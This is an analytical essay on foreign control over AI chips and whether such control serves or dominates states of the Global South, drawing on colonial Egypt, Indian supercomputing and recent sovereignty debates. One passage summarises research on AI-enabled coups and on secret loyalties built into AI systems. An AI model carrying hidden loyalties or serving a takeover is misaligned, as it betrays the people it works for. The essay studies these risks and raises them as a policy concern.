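In September 1881 Colonel Ahmad Urabi, an officer from a peasant family, led troops to Khedive Tawfiq's palace. The soldiers had grievances, mainly against the Turkish-speaking elite who held the senior posts, but they also demanded a parliament. Tawfiq gave way. When the new Chamber of Delegates met that winter, it accepted that Egypt had to pay its debts and asked to vote on the half of the budget that did not go to the debt. The controllers objected that reckless spending in that half could leave the state unable to pay its creditors. In January 1882 Britain and France sent a joint note promising to support the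 khedive, but its main effect was to unite the delegates with the army. A new government, with Urabi as minister of war, accepted the chamber's demand.

Riots in Alexandria in June killed about 50 Europeans and probably a larger number of Egyptians. In July the British fleet bombarded the city, while France withdrew its ships. A British army defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir in September and occupied the country. Historians still dispute whether Britain was more worried about the bondholders, the Suez Canal or its own prestige. In 1883 Britain replaced the Dual Control with a British financial adviser. In January 1884 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, made clear that Egyptian ministers who would not follow British advice had to leave office. Britain repeatedly described the occupation as temporary, but its last garrison did not leave until 1956.

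### How far the comparison with Egypt goes

Egypt shows that a foreign check on a bad ruler can become a check on the people who replace him. Creditors wanted controllers because Ismail spent recklessly and answered to nobody. By 1882 he was gone, and the controllers were resisting a chamber, elected on a narrow franchise, that wanted to supervise spending itself. This was consistent with the creditors' interests, since a parliament could threaten their payments as easily as a khedive could. A foreign keyholder appointed to restrain a dictator's use of AI might likewise have interests that remain after the dictator is gone.

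The case also shows that a keyholder needs little formal power, since the controllers of 1879 could not veto anything. The power to refuse a chip licence is more direct than any they had, and a keyholder can use it from another continent without paying for a fleet.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. The controllers supervised the whole budget, while most poorer countries run only a small but growing part of the state on AI. A keyholder who can stop the chips has no need to send troops, so a dispute over compute is less likely to end in an occupation. Egypt's location on the route to India gave Britain a reason to stay that it would not have had in most countries. The Dual Control was meant to collect debts, whereas a veto meant to protect citizens could have narrower grounds and holders with no financial stake in the outcome, as long as the rules ensuring this stayed in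 place.

### Whether a state's independence should come before its citizens' freedom

A state can also dominate its own citizens. A Kenyan journalist whose government reads her messages may reasonably care more about that than about who licenses the government's chips. Some postcolonial leaders treated the foreign threat as the only one that mattered. Nkrumah's government used preventive detention, a colonial-era power to lock people up before they had done anything. The United States helped bring about the 1966 coup that removed him, but many Ghanaians welcomed it. Getachew, who has much sympathy for Nkrumah's international aims, says that the threat from abroad became an "alibi" for authoritarian rule at home.

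Foreign and domestic domination can also reinforce each other. According to Cooke, when Zimbabwe's government bought mass surveillance technology from the Chinese company CloudWalk, the deal included handing over the biometric data of millions of Zimbabweans. These people had no real say over what the government or the company did with their data.

The classic liberal argument for leaving such governments alone comes from John Stuart Mill's essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill thought people have to win freedom from their own rulers themselves, because if they do not care enough about it to fight, they will not keep it once the foreign army leaves. He made an exception where another foreign power was already supporting the despot, because then the contest was no longer a fair test of what the people wanted.

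Mill did not extend this argument to everyone. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he wrote in the same essay that "barbarians have no rights as a nation" beyond a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. He defended the annexation of Awadh as an overdue duty, reasoning that Britain shared responsibility for the king's misrule because British troops had protected him from rebellion. A country that supplies a dictator with AI chips might owe something to his subjects on similar grounds. But it could usually meet that obligation by not supplying him, which does not require a permanent key.

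Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), keeps Mill's argument but drops the exclusion. Citizens may rebel against a tyrant, but foreigners should generally presume that a government "fits" its community, because they know too little about its history and conflicts to judge. Walzer allows intervention to help a people fighting for its own independence, to balance another power's intervention in a civil war, and to stop massacre or enslavement, but not to end an ordinary dictatorship. On this view, outsiders could cut off computers used to help organise a massacre, but not those the government used to rig an election.

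The American philosopher David Luban replied in two 1980 articles that Walzer's argument confuses states with peoples. A people may have formed a community without ever agreeing to the government that rules them. Walzer's argument protects the community's right to shape its own life, but it benefits whoever controls the police. Luban wrote that some governments fit their people only as a boot fits a face. He would judge an intervention by whether it defends basic human rights, including physical security and subsistence, without doing disproportionate harm.

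Luban seems right about this, and AI strengthens his point. Mill assumed that a determined population could eventually defeat its rulers. If a government can watch everyone and needs few soldiers or clerks to do it, a failed revolt is weak evidence of how much people wanted one. All three writers were also discussing armies, and stopping a data centre will usually kill fewer people than an invasion, though not if hospitals depend on it. The case for leaving a dictator's computers alone should therefore be weaker than the case for not invading his country.

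Pettit largely agrees with Luban about oppressive states. He argues that only states that represent their people have a claim to be free from domination, and that extending this claim to murderous governments would be "madness", a word that Dorothea Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016) quotes against him. But he thinks help for an oppressed people should come from many states acting together, because a single benefactor might dominate the people it rescued. He also thinks the help should rest on widely accepted standards and aim to get the state working properly again.

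Gädeke thinks Pettit still concedes too much. She imagines a small dictatorship dominated by a far more powerful neighbour. Rebels overthrow the dictator, set up a free government and then discover that they can carry out only the plans the neighbour tolerates. The neighbour had therefore been dominating the people as well as the dictatorship, since it limited what they could build in its place. Egypt's Chamber of Delegates was in much the same position in 1882. Gädeke does not rule out all interference, but she argues that a good reason for a single act of interference does not justify domination, which is a lasting relationship. If the powerful state alone judges whether its reasons are good enough, it already has the arbitrary power it was supposed to be justifying.

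Luban's argument can justify stopping a particular government's computers during a massacre, but it does not justify giving a foreign government the power to stop them at any time and for any reason. Defenders of a standing veto could rightly answer that nobody can build an off-switch in the middle of a massacre, so someone must hold the power beforehand. But the keyholders for Petrie's chips are settled before production, so a country that became a democracy would inherit the ones chosen when it was a dictatorship. Any acceptable veto would need limits on the grounds for refusal and somebody other than the keyholder to enforce them.

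*The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses Laura Valentini's objection that Ypi does not make clear whether colonialism denies equality to the colonised as individuals or to the group they form. The answer makes little practical difference for a democracy but a large one for a dictatorship, because if the group is wronged, the dictator will claim to speak for it.

### Whether a treaty with an exit still dominates

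A host state might agree to foreign keys by treaty. Pettit distinguishes constraints that a state endorses, such as those of a treaty it has joined, from those that outsiders force on it. Joining the European Union limited what Ireland's parliament could do, but few people would call Ireland a colony, since it joined after a referendum, helps to make the rules and can leave.

Signing is not enough on its own, however. In Egypt, only Ismail signed. Ypi requires consent but calls it an imperfect guide to what people want, because a stronger party can manipulate it. Under the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs gave up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", but under the Māori text they kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship. Ypi also points out that many indigenous peoples signed treaties when they already depended on goods Europeans had introduced,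 such as guns and alcohol. A government that already runs its tax office on a foreign cloud would likewise find it hard to refuse new terms from the provider's country.

A right to leave helps a country only if it can leave without serious harm to itself. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Belfield's model for a chip agreement, can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and kept its reactor. If a country left a chip treaty, its chips might stop working a few days later, when their licences ran out, and that prospect would discourage it from leaving. The treaty could make the right to leave much more useful by obliging keyholders to leave a departing member's existing chips in working order.

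It would also make the veto much less useful to the people it is supposed to protect. A president who wanted to turn AI against his opponents could withdraw from the treaty first and keep the computers. So the easier a treaty is to leave, the less it dominates the state and the less it restrains the ruler. The treaty could reduce this conflict by taking the decision away from the ruler, for instance by requiring a referendum and a year's notice before withdrawal takes effect. That would bind the president more tightly than the public, as a constitution does. But a president who can rig an election can also rig a referendum, so someone would have to judge whether the vote was fair. If the keyholders did so, they could refuse to recognise a genuine vote to leave.

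## What governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America have said and done

Many governments in the Global South object to depending on foreign technology, but most of them continue to buy it. These positions are compatible, since a government may dislike a supplier's terms and still have no better offer. Speeches and draft strategies are therefore weaker evidence of policy than budgets and purchases. India has the longest record of both objecting and buying, as it was already arguing with the US government over the terms of a supercomputer sale in 1986.

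### India's Cray and the PARAM computers

India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could finish a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, over half the period being forecast. But the same computer could help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union. American negotiators at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands.

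India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24. It settled for the smaller X-MP/14 in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). A minister told the upper house of India's parliament that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and contained the same technology (Rajya Sabha, 1987). In an earlier private letter to President Reagan, Gandhi had accepted the offer but hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987).

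The conditions continued after delivery, and the United States kept the Cray under its own direct security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* by Martin and Raghuram. In 1992 the Indian press reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use it for urgent work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. Cray's officials cited this as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993). India owned the computer but could not decide which of its engineers used it. Many people would accept the purpose of that restriction, though Washington was itself cooperating with India on the aircraft.

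In 1987 India also decided to build its own supercomputers, and in August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with about $12 million for three years. In *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, Patnaik attributes the decision to delays in getting the first Cray and a belief that Indian scientists could do the work. The project began before the better-known dispute over a second Cray, which the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered for $10 million. Auerbach reports that India gave up on that order in December 1992, after officials in Washington argued for two years about safeguards. Business Standard instead blames a limit on computer speed that the United States imposed in 1991. Both may have contributed.

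C-DAC's computer, PARAM, linked up to 256 ordinary processors to share a calculation. C-DAC had a prototype in about two years and delivered the full machine in August 1991, on time and within budget. A PARAM cost about $350,000, and early buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Auerbach describes the latest model as 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, but that comparison probably uses theoretical peak speeds. According to Patnaik, the first 256-processor PARAM reached only 10 to 20 percent of its peak speed in real work.

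PARAM also depended on foreign suppliers for its processors, which came first from Inmos, a British firm, and then from Intel. C-DAC developed the rest of the system itself, and "only the chips were imported", as Patnaik puts it. This was a tolerable risk because such processors were cheap and widely available, so no government could easily have kept them from India. Today's AI accelerators are scarce and come mostly from one company, so India could repeat C-DAC's method only if it could first get them.

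American officials and companies disagreed about the export controls. Before the second sale collapsed, The Washington Post (1990) published an argument that selling supercomputers to Brazil, Israel and India would help their secret nuclear weapons programmes. Gary Milhollin, who ran an arms-control group in Washington, told Auerbach that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. A Cray representative complained that the US government had created a competitor. The controls may have slowed India's weapons work but did not stop it. India's main nuclear laboratory built its own parallel computer, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

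By 1996 the same laboratory was planning to buy a Cray, and the weather centre reportedly wanted a newer one. An engineer who had helped move the centre's forecasting program to PARAM told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Cray's parent company, so he had a conflict of interest. C-DAC's director insisted that PARAM had met the benchmarks. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that once the laboratories had Crays they would neglect their own machines, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

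India ended up both using foreign supercomputers and building its own. Its Ministry of Earth Sciences deployed two Crays under a $67 million contract, and R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers* describes them as the country's largest supercomputing resource at the time. C-DAC still builds PARAM machines for the National Supercomputing Mission, which the Department of Science and Technology helps run.

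### India's response to the June 2026 shutdown

The IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), mainly helps Indians access chips. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the mission has made more than 38,000 available. That is about three quarters of the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let India import over three years, though many of the mission's chips are weaker. Nearly all the mission's chips are American designs, and private cloud companies own most of them and rent them out at subsidised prices.

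India was Anthropic's second-largest market when Washington made the company withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Stan's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reports that within two days Indians were debating an annual AI fund of 500 billion rupees, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Others wanted to switch to open-source and Chinese models. The US official David Sacks tried to ease concerns, saying he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and the controls could end quickly, according to India Gazette's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*.

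The Indian government responded more modestly. It asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to close them, according to an unnamed source cited by Kumar. This may lead to a larger mission or a new one. At about the same time, President Macron said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*). *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes such partnerships as an attempt to build a "third pole" beside the United States and China.

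India also asked Washington for an assurance about access to AI technology. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, raised the shutdown at a June summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that wants AI supply chains free of China. He said American officials had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). In a report from the Indian news agency ANI, he described a narrower assurance, that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners" (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026).

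The promise has some value, but less than the headlines suggested. Krishnan did not describe a written agreement, and the United States would presumably decide which partners it trusted. He also said that American officials were considering reviewing models before their release. If they blocked a model at that stage, India would never get it, but this would not break the promise, which covers only access already provided.

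Yadav (2026), who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, argues in *The fable lesson* that India should buy AI from several countries and use the size of its market to bargain for reliable access, rather than try to build everything itself. He thinks no large AI company can ignore so many users. In his view, India lacks the chip industry and computing power to match the best American models soon, and trying would take money from tools for farming, health and Indian languages that it can build well. He also quotes an Indian founder whose business was hurt by the shutdown, and who warned that diversification would gain time but not independence.

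Yadav is probably right about the cost of self-sufficiency, but the June order is an awkward example for his case because it came from a government, not a company. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its Indian customers, and that did not help them. India's big market gives it more influence over companies, as Nayara's quick reconnection suggests, than over an American security decision. The market did get Krishnan a hearing in Washington, which Zambia could not count on. Yadav's advice also leaves room for some domestic capacity. PARAM was useful because it gave India an alternative, which let it threaten to stop buying from a foreign supplier.

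### African drafts and declarations

Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have released draft AI policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to the news site iAfrica. South Africa came to the same conclusion in a draft that its communications department published on 10 April 2026 and withdrew later that month. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) reports that officials had used AI to help write the draft and that the AI had invented academic citations.

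These drafts do not propose to stop using foreign companies. According to iAfrica, experts who advise the governments told the news site Rest of World that they want more control over data, more local talent and better terms from suppliers. Rachel Adams, who works on AI and inequality, said that digital sovereignty for Africa "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". She would start with public procurement, African-language data and clearer accountability for foreign providers.

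Kenya has already bargained over one project. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 wanted the government to commit to buying computing from their planned billion-dollar data centre. The government made no such commitment, and the project stalled. SAIIA attributes the suspension to the site's electricity needs, which may also have made the commitment less attractive.

Rwanda has taken a different approach by signing a partnership with Anthropic that includes training for Rwandans. A researcher at Adams's centre objects that the government is absorbing the cost of getting people to adopt Anthropic's product. Rwanda has also worked with Singapore on an AI playbook for small states. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, the playbook recommends that these states pool their demand and talent. The two policies are compatible, since a country can negotiate with a supplier now and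 look for allies before the next contract.

At a round table during a UN Economic Commission for Africa conference in Tangier in April 2026, officials and executives called for "sovereign data", meaning data that African countries would store, process and govern on the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026). Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, warned that imported models might not reflect African languages and needs. The head of Africa Data Centres, part of Cassava, said the continent needed ten times its current capacity, an expansion that would benefit his company.

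The most practical proposal in Tangier was for "data embassies", shared facilities where a country could store its data across the border without giving up authority over it. A small state could avoid the cost of its own data centre, but it would depend on a neighbour for electricity and physical security. Botswana's finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, told the meeting that "the time for planning alone is over". The report of the meeting describes no joint purchase or binding commitment.

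According to TRT World's *Digital sovereignty*, Zambia and Zimbabwe refused US health packages because of the terms. Zambia's package was worth more than $1 billion, and its terms included access to health data and critical minerals. Zimbabwe's was worth $367 million. *Digital sovereignty* also reports that at least 14 African countries accepted funding under the same initiative.

The largest plan for shared compute is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which African leaders announced in Kigali in April 2025. Its targets include 12,000 Nvidia chips for centres in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. These five countries would share less than a third as many chips as the IndiaAI Mission offers in India alone. Hilda Barasa, an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute in Kenya, favours a regional approach because she thinks no African country has enough computing work to justify building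 its own centres. But she also says that coordination takes more resources than people expect, and that governments are always tempted to make their own deals.

South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, set out both halves of this policy in one speech in November 2026. "Adoption is not the same as ownership," he told a technology festival in Cape Town, according to *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* (Tredger, 2026). He also promised data-centre investors, including global cloud companies, less red tape and rules they could plan around for 10 or 20 years. He wanted African savings to finance African data centres so that pensioners would earn the returns. That would address part of the complaint about profits leaving the continent, but pension funds that owned data centres still could not overrule decisions by Nvidia or the US Commerce Department.

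South Africa's 2021 draft policy on data and cloud computing would have treated data generated in the country as South African property. The final policy, published in 2024, dropped that claim.

### Brazil's sovereign cloud and Mexico's supercomputer

Brazil's worries about American technology go back at least to 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that US intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. She complained to the UN General Assembly, and Brazil backed an undersea cable to Portugal that would bypass the United States. It opened in 2021. But Jiang and Belli (2024) point out in *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS* that soon after her speech Rousseff promoted Facebook's free, limited internet service in Brazil. They see this as typical of a country whose policy changes with its politics. In 2019 Jair Bolsonaro's government announced that it would sell Serpro and Dataprev,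 the state companies that run many of the government's computers and databases. Congress delayed the sale until President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in 2023 and stopped it.

Serpro and Dataprev now run Brazil's sovereign cloud, which keeps government data in their own data centres. The equipment and software still come largely from foreign companies, including Amazon, Google, Oracle and Huawei. In Cruzes's terms, Brazil has gained legal sovereignty and some operational sovereignty, because state employees run the data centres and no foreign company can lock them out. But Brazil needs foreign companies for updates and spare parts.

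Brazil's AI plan, published in July 2024, promised about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years, including money for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. That September, President Lula told the UN General Assembly that AI was becoming an oligopoly of knowledge, controlled by a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He wanted AI that also reflected the Global South. A year later, his government offered tax breaks to companies that built data centres in Brazil if they met conditions such as reserving at least a tenth of their capacity for the domestic market. Foreign companies could qualify, and American companies also avoid the US chip licence that Brazilian buyers now need.

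The risk of dependence became much more concrete in 2025. On 30 July the US Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge overseeing former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial for plotting a coup. The Treasury used the Global Magnitsky Act, a law meant for human rights abusers and corrupt officials, and accused him of arbitrary detentions and suppressing free speech. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him.

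The sanctions also affected him in Brasília. A Brazilian bank reportedly cancelled one of his cards, which ran on an American network, and offered him a Brazilian one. In August another Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign orders did not automatically take effect in Brazil. Banks then risked breaking Brazilian law if they applied the sanctions and losing their American business if they ignored them. Their shares fell sharply the day after the ruling.

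Lula called the American interference in Brazil's courts unacceptable. The sanctions named a person and not the Supreme Court, so they did not require American companies to stop serving the court, but Brazilian officials could easily imagine sanctions that would. The United States lifted the sanctions in December 2025, after the court had convicted Bolsonaro.

This case matters to the wider dispute because the US government claimed to be protecting Brazilians from one of their own officials, Alexandre de Moraes. Some Brazilians also thought Moraes had gone too far in ordering social media companies to remove accounts. But President Trump had called Jair Bolsonaro's trial a witch-hunt and imposed tariffs on Brazil partly because of it, so concern for free speech was probably not the whole motive.

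Brazil was less exposed because it had its own payment system. Its central bank introduced Pix, a free instant payment service, in 2020. Jiang and Belli report that 70 percent of Brazilians use it, and that instant electronic payments previously went through networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which charged about 3 percent. A few months before Pix appeared, the central bank suspended WhatsApp's rival service to protect competition and privacy. In July 2025 the US trade representative opened an investigation into Brazil that covered, among other things, the advantages it gave its own payment system. Building a substitute for an American service may therefore reduce a country's exposure but attract trade pressure from the US.

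In November 2025, Mexican President Claudia Sheinbaum's government announced plans for a public supercomputer called Coatlicue. It would have 14,480 accelerators, cost about 6 billion pesos ($330 million), and be several times as powerful as any existing machine in Latin America. Sheinbaum described it as belonging to the Mexican people. The government intends to use it to forecast weather and check tax and customs records, among other jobs, and to rent some capacity to companies. If the project goes as planned, Mexico will decide who uses the machine, which India could not do with its first Cray, but it will still have to buy replacement chips abroad.

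### China's complaint to Nvidia

People disagree about whether China belongs to the Global South. *Contesting Digital Sovereignty* (Jiang and Belli, 2024) describes its position as an awkward "in-betweenness". About 600 million Chinese live on roughly 1,000 yuan ($154) a month, and China calls itself a developing country. But it is also the world's second-largest economy, and the paper cites scholars who distinguish a "Power South", including China and India, from a "Poor South". The difference is especially large for AI compute. The United States restricts the supply of chips to both China and several African countries, but Chinese companies also operate clouds in those African countries and could cut off their access.

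On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted advanced exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips as mature. It told the company to explain itself and provide documents.

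Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" that would allow remote control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also criticised the American proposals. He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, because nobody could guarantee that only the right people would use it. He distinguished such a switch from software that a customer chooses to install, for example to monitor a chip's performance.

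China has not published technical evidence of an off-switch in the H20, so Nvidia's denial is more credible. The regulator also had another reason to complain, since Chinese chipmakers would benefit if customers distrusted Nvidia. Its suspicion still had some basis, because Congress was considering the Chip Security Act and Western researchers were openly designing chips that need foreign permission to run. A government that buys AI chips cannot easily check what is inside them, so the fear of an off-switch may drive customers away from American chips before anyone has built one.

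China could act on its complaint, unlike Kenya or Mexico, because Huawei and others make substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip. This did some harm to China's AI developers, and many companies kept trying to get Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad, which is why the US government wrote its November 2026 rule.

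China has also tried to use this grievance to gain a leading role. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China launched it in 2026. Smaller states may welcome a forum that the United States does not dominate, but they would still need chips, and China has few to spare. A country that moved its ministries to a Chinese cloud would also have to consider what China might do in a dispute.

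### Whether sovereignty is a cover for control

Governments usually say they want digital sovereignty to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and keep the freedom to make their own rules. Belli (2025) writes in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* that the BRICS states share both interests. Neither goal requires a government to spy on its citizens, but a ministry that gains control of servers from a foreign company can also read the data on them.

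Jiang and Belli are sympathetic to much of what these states have built, but they warn that governments often use the language of digital sovereignty "to disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means". Russia is their clearest example. Since 2015 it has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. It presents its interception system and its national segment of the internet as security measures, but it has used the same measures to monitor citizens and block content it dislikes.

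They think democracies face the temptation too. South Africa's Films and Publications Amendment Act, which took effect in 2022, requires internet providers to remove incitement to imminent violence, war propaganda, hate speech and child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Providers must also give the publisher's identity to a state board or the police. A broad reading of "hatred" could expose a government's critics, though most people would want some of this material removed. Another example is India's 2023 data protection law, which limits what companies may do with personal data but lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds that include the "sovereignty and integrity of India". Ministers said the exemption was necessary for national security and emergencies.

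Officials justify digital sovereignty partly by citing foreign threats, which are real. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of US sanctions, and Russia's central bank created its own card system, Mir. Officials also argue that states have a right to choose their own path. In 2011 and 2015, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, proposed an international code of conduct that called for respect for sovereignty and for the diversity of countries' "history, culture and social systems". *Digital Sovereignty in China, Russia, and India* quotes this alongside critics who see the organisation as a successful promoter of digital authoritarianism.

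Another reply is that Western governments are in no position to lecture. Jiang and Belli agree that the Snowden leaks damaged the standing of the United States and its allies, which had promoted internet freedom while running huge surveillance programmes. This is a fair answer to Western diplomats, but it does not help Russians whose own government reads their messages.

At the UN in 2013, Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, defended both her country's sovereignty and the right to privacy, and recalled that she had fought against authoritarianism and censorship herself. Brazil's 2014 internet law put some of this into practice. It protects users' data from companies and requires police to get a court order before obtaining the contents of private messages.

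## The case that foreign keyholders protect citizens from their own rulers

Brazil's internet law relies on judges to keep the police out of people's private messages, which works only while the government leaves the judges alone. In June 2022, President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed 57 judges at once. Defenders of foreign keys point out that a president can likewise arrest or replace anyone at home who has the power to switch off his computers, but cannot arrest an official in another country.

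### Why AI could make rulers harder to refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army would not fire on protesters to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep control with very little human help. A head of government could fill the army and the ministries with systems that obey him alone. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a system that others then deploy, or use exclusive access to the best AI to plan a takeover and develop weapons for it.

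The argument about hidden loyalties in AI systems mainly concerns the countries and companies that build the most advanced AI. In a country that imports its AI, a system could be secretly loyal to the foreign supplier, so the argument also supports people who want less foreign control.

Many rulers already have little reason to care what their citizens want. Krasner, in *Building Democracy After Conflict* (2005), gives several causes: borders are fixed, states are rarely destroyed by force, foreign aid keeps coming, and a government can fund itself by exporting raw materials. Such a ruler still needs enough people to staff the police, but would need the public even less if AI did that work.

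But the ruler would need compute. The strongest case for a foreign key is that whoever can withhold compute could do what the Bangladeshi soldiers did, and the ruler could not jail the keyholder, threaten their family or promote a more obedient deputy.

In a note for Forethought, William MacAskill gives two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies with such power more than a single democracy. Each member would fear losing power to the others and so would demand checks. Would-be autocrats are also unusual among democratic leaders, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to be one than a leader picked at random. MacAskill was writing about an AGI project, and only the second reason applies fully to a group that holds the keys to Kenya's chips. Fear of each other would lead the members to protect themselves, but none of them would lose power if the group treated Kenya badly.

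The premise about AI is also truer in some areas than in others so far. Governments already buy software that matches faces and searches intercepted messages. But no government has replaced its infantry or riot police with machines, so for now a ruler still has to worry about soldiers who refuse orders.

### Krasner's shared sovereignty

Earlier proposals for outside checks on bad governments met objections that apply to compute too. In *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), Stephen Krasner argued that the usual rules, under which states recognise each other and stay out of each other's affairs, no longer worked for collapsed and badly governed states. He proposed agreements under which outsiders would share authority with local officials over particular functions of government.

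Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, distinguishes three kinds of sovereignty that explain how this could be lawful. A state has international legal sovereignty if other states recognise it, which entitles it to sign any agreement it likes. It has Westphalian sovereignty if outsiders do not interfere in its institutions, and domestic sovereignty if its government functions. Sierra Leone in the late 1990s had international legal sovereignty but very little domestic sovereignty, and its government had less than a tenth of the revenue of Palo Alto, a Californian city of 59,000 people. Such a state can lawfully sign away some of its freedom from interference in the hope of getting a government that works. A treaty that let foreigners hold the keys to a country's chips would be the same kind of bargain.

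Krasner prefers agreements that all the relevant parties enter voluntarily. In Boston Review in 2009, he gave the example of Liberia, where donor-appointed representatives held executive authority in key ministries. He accepted that imposed control is much harder to justify, citing Iraq and Afghanistan, but thought there might sometimes be no better alternative.

A ruler who wants chips for his secret police may accept a foreign key if he can't get them any other way. Compute differs in this respect from Krasner's examples, which are open to the objection that a ruler who plans to abuse his power has no reason to sign. An agreement on compute is therefore easier to reach, but it is also less voluntary because the country's hospitals and universities need the chips too.

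### Collier's guarantee for elected governments

In his 2009 book *Wars, Guns, and Votes* and the Prospect article *More coups please*, the Oxford economist Paul Collier proposed that outsiders protect some governments and withdraw protection from others. He argued that rulers of very poor countries had learned to win elections through bribery, intimidation and fraud, which could roughly triple an autocrat's remaining time in power. Foreign governments were unwilling to invade over a stolen election, and rulers did not believe threats to cut their aid, so the only force they feared was their own army.

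Collier therefore proposed to make protection against coups depend on the verdict of election monitors. If the monitors judged an election free and fair, foreign governments would promise to do their best to put down any coup against the winner. If the monitors judged it unfair, the promise would lapse, and the army would know that nobody would stop a coup. The ruler would then have a reason to count the votes honestly.

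His example was Senegal's 2000 election. In his account, the army had learned that France would no longer protect governments in its former colonies from coups, and quietly warned President Abdou Diouf not to steal the vote. Diouf conceded before officials announced all the results. But his opponent, Abdoulaye Wade, won more than 58 percent in the second round, so Diouf may simply have seen that he had lost.

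*War, Guns and Votes*, Oxfam's review of Collier's book, reports his estimate that the old French guarantee had reduced the risk of conflict by about 75 percent. Even if that figure is right, it concerns peace rather than accountability, because France had protected autocrats as well as elected leaders. The part of the plan meant to keep rulers honest had almost no track record.

William Easterly, an economist at New York University, attacked the plan in Boston Review. He wrote that people overused the word "neocolonial", but that for Collier's recommendations "one could drop the 'neo.'" He also accused Collier of running many statistical tests and reporting the ones that worked, and he thought anyone who wanted to send armies into poor countries should bear the burden of proof.

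The anthropologist Mike McGovern's criticism is harder for Collier to dismiss, because in 2004 McGovern had himself recommended intrusive foreign oversight of public money in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Five years later he considered the Liberian version a qualified success, but thought it depended partly on the size of Liberia's economy and how easily outsiders could isolate the revenue that politicians might steal. He doubted it would work in the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo, or in Haiti, where the revenue was harder to isolate. A foreign key has a similar weakness, because it works best where a government's computing passes through a few licensed data centres.

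McGovern's main objection was that one coup encourages the next. In Mauritania, officers who overthrew a dictator in 2005 won praise abroad for holding orderly elections and giving up power within 19 months. In 2008 some of the same officers overthrew the elected government. He also cited Madagascar, where officers had just helped Andry Rajoelina take power. Later events there supported his point. In October 2025, soldiers from a unit that had backed Rajoelina in 2009 turned against him and installed a colonel.

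He also saw a double standard, because nobody would have invited American generals to take over after the disputed US election of 2000. He added that outsiders would have judged that election partly by their own politics.
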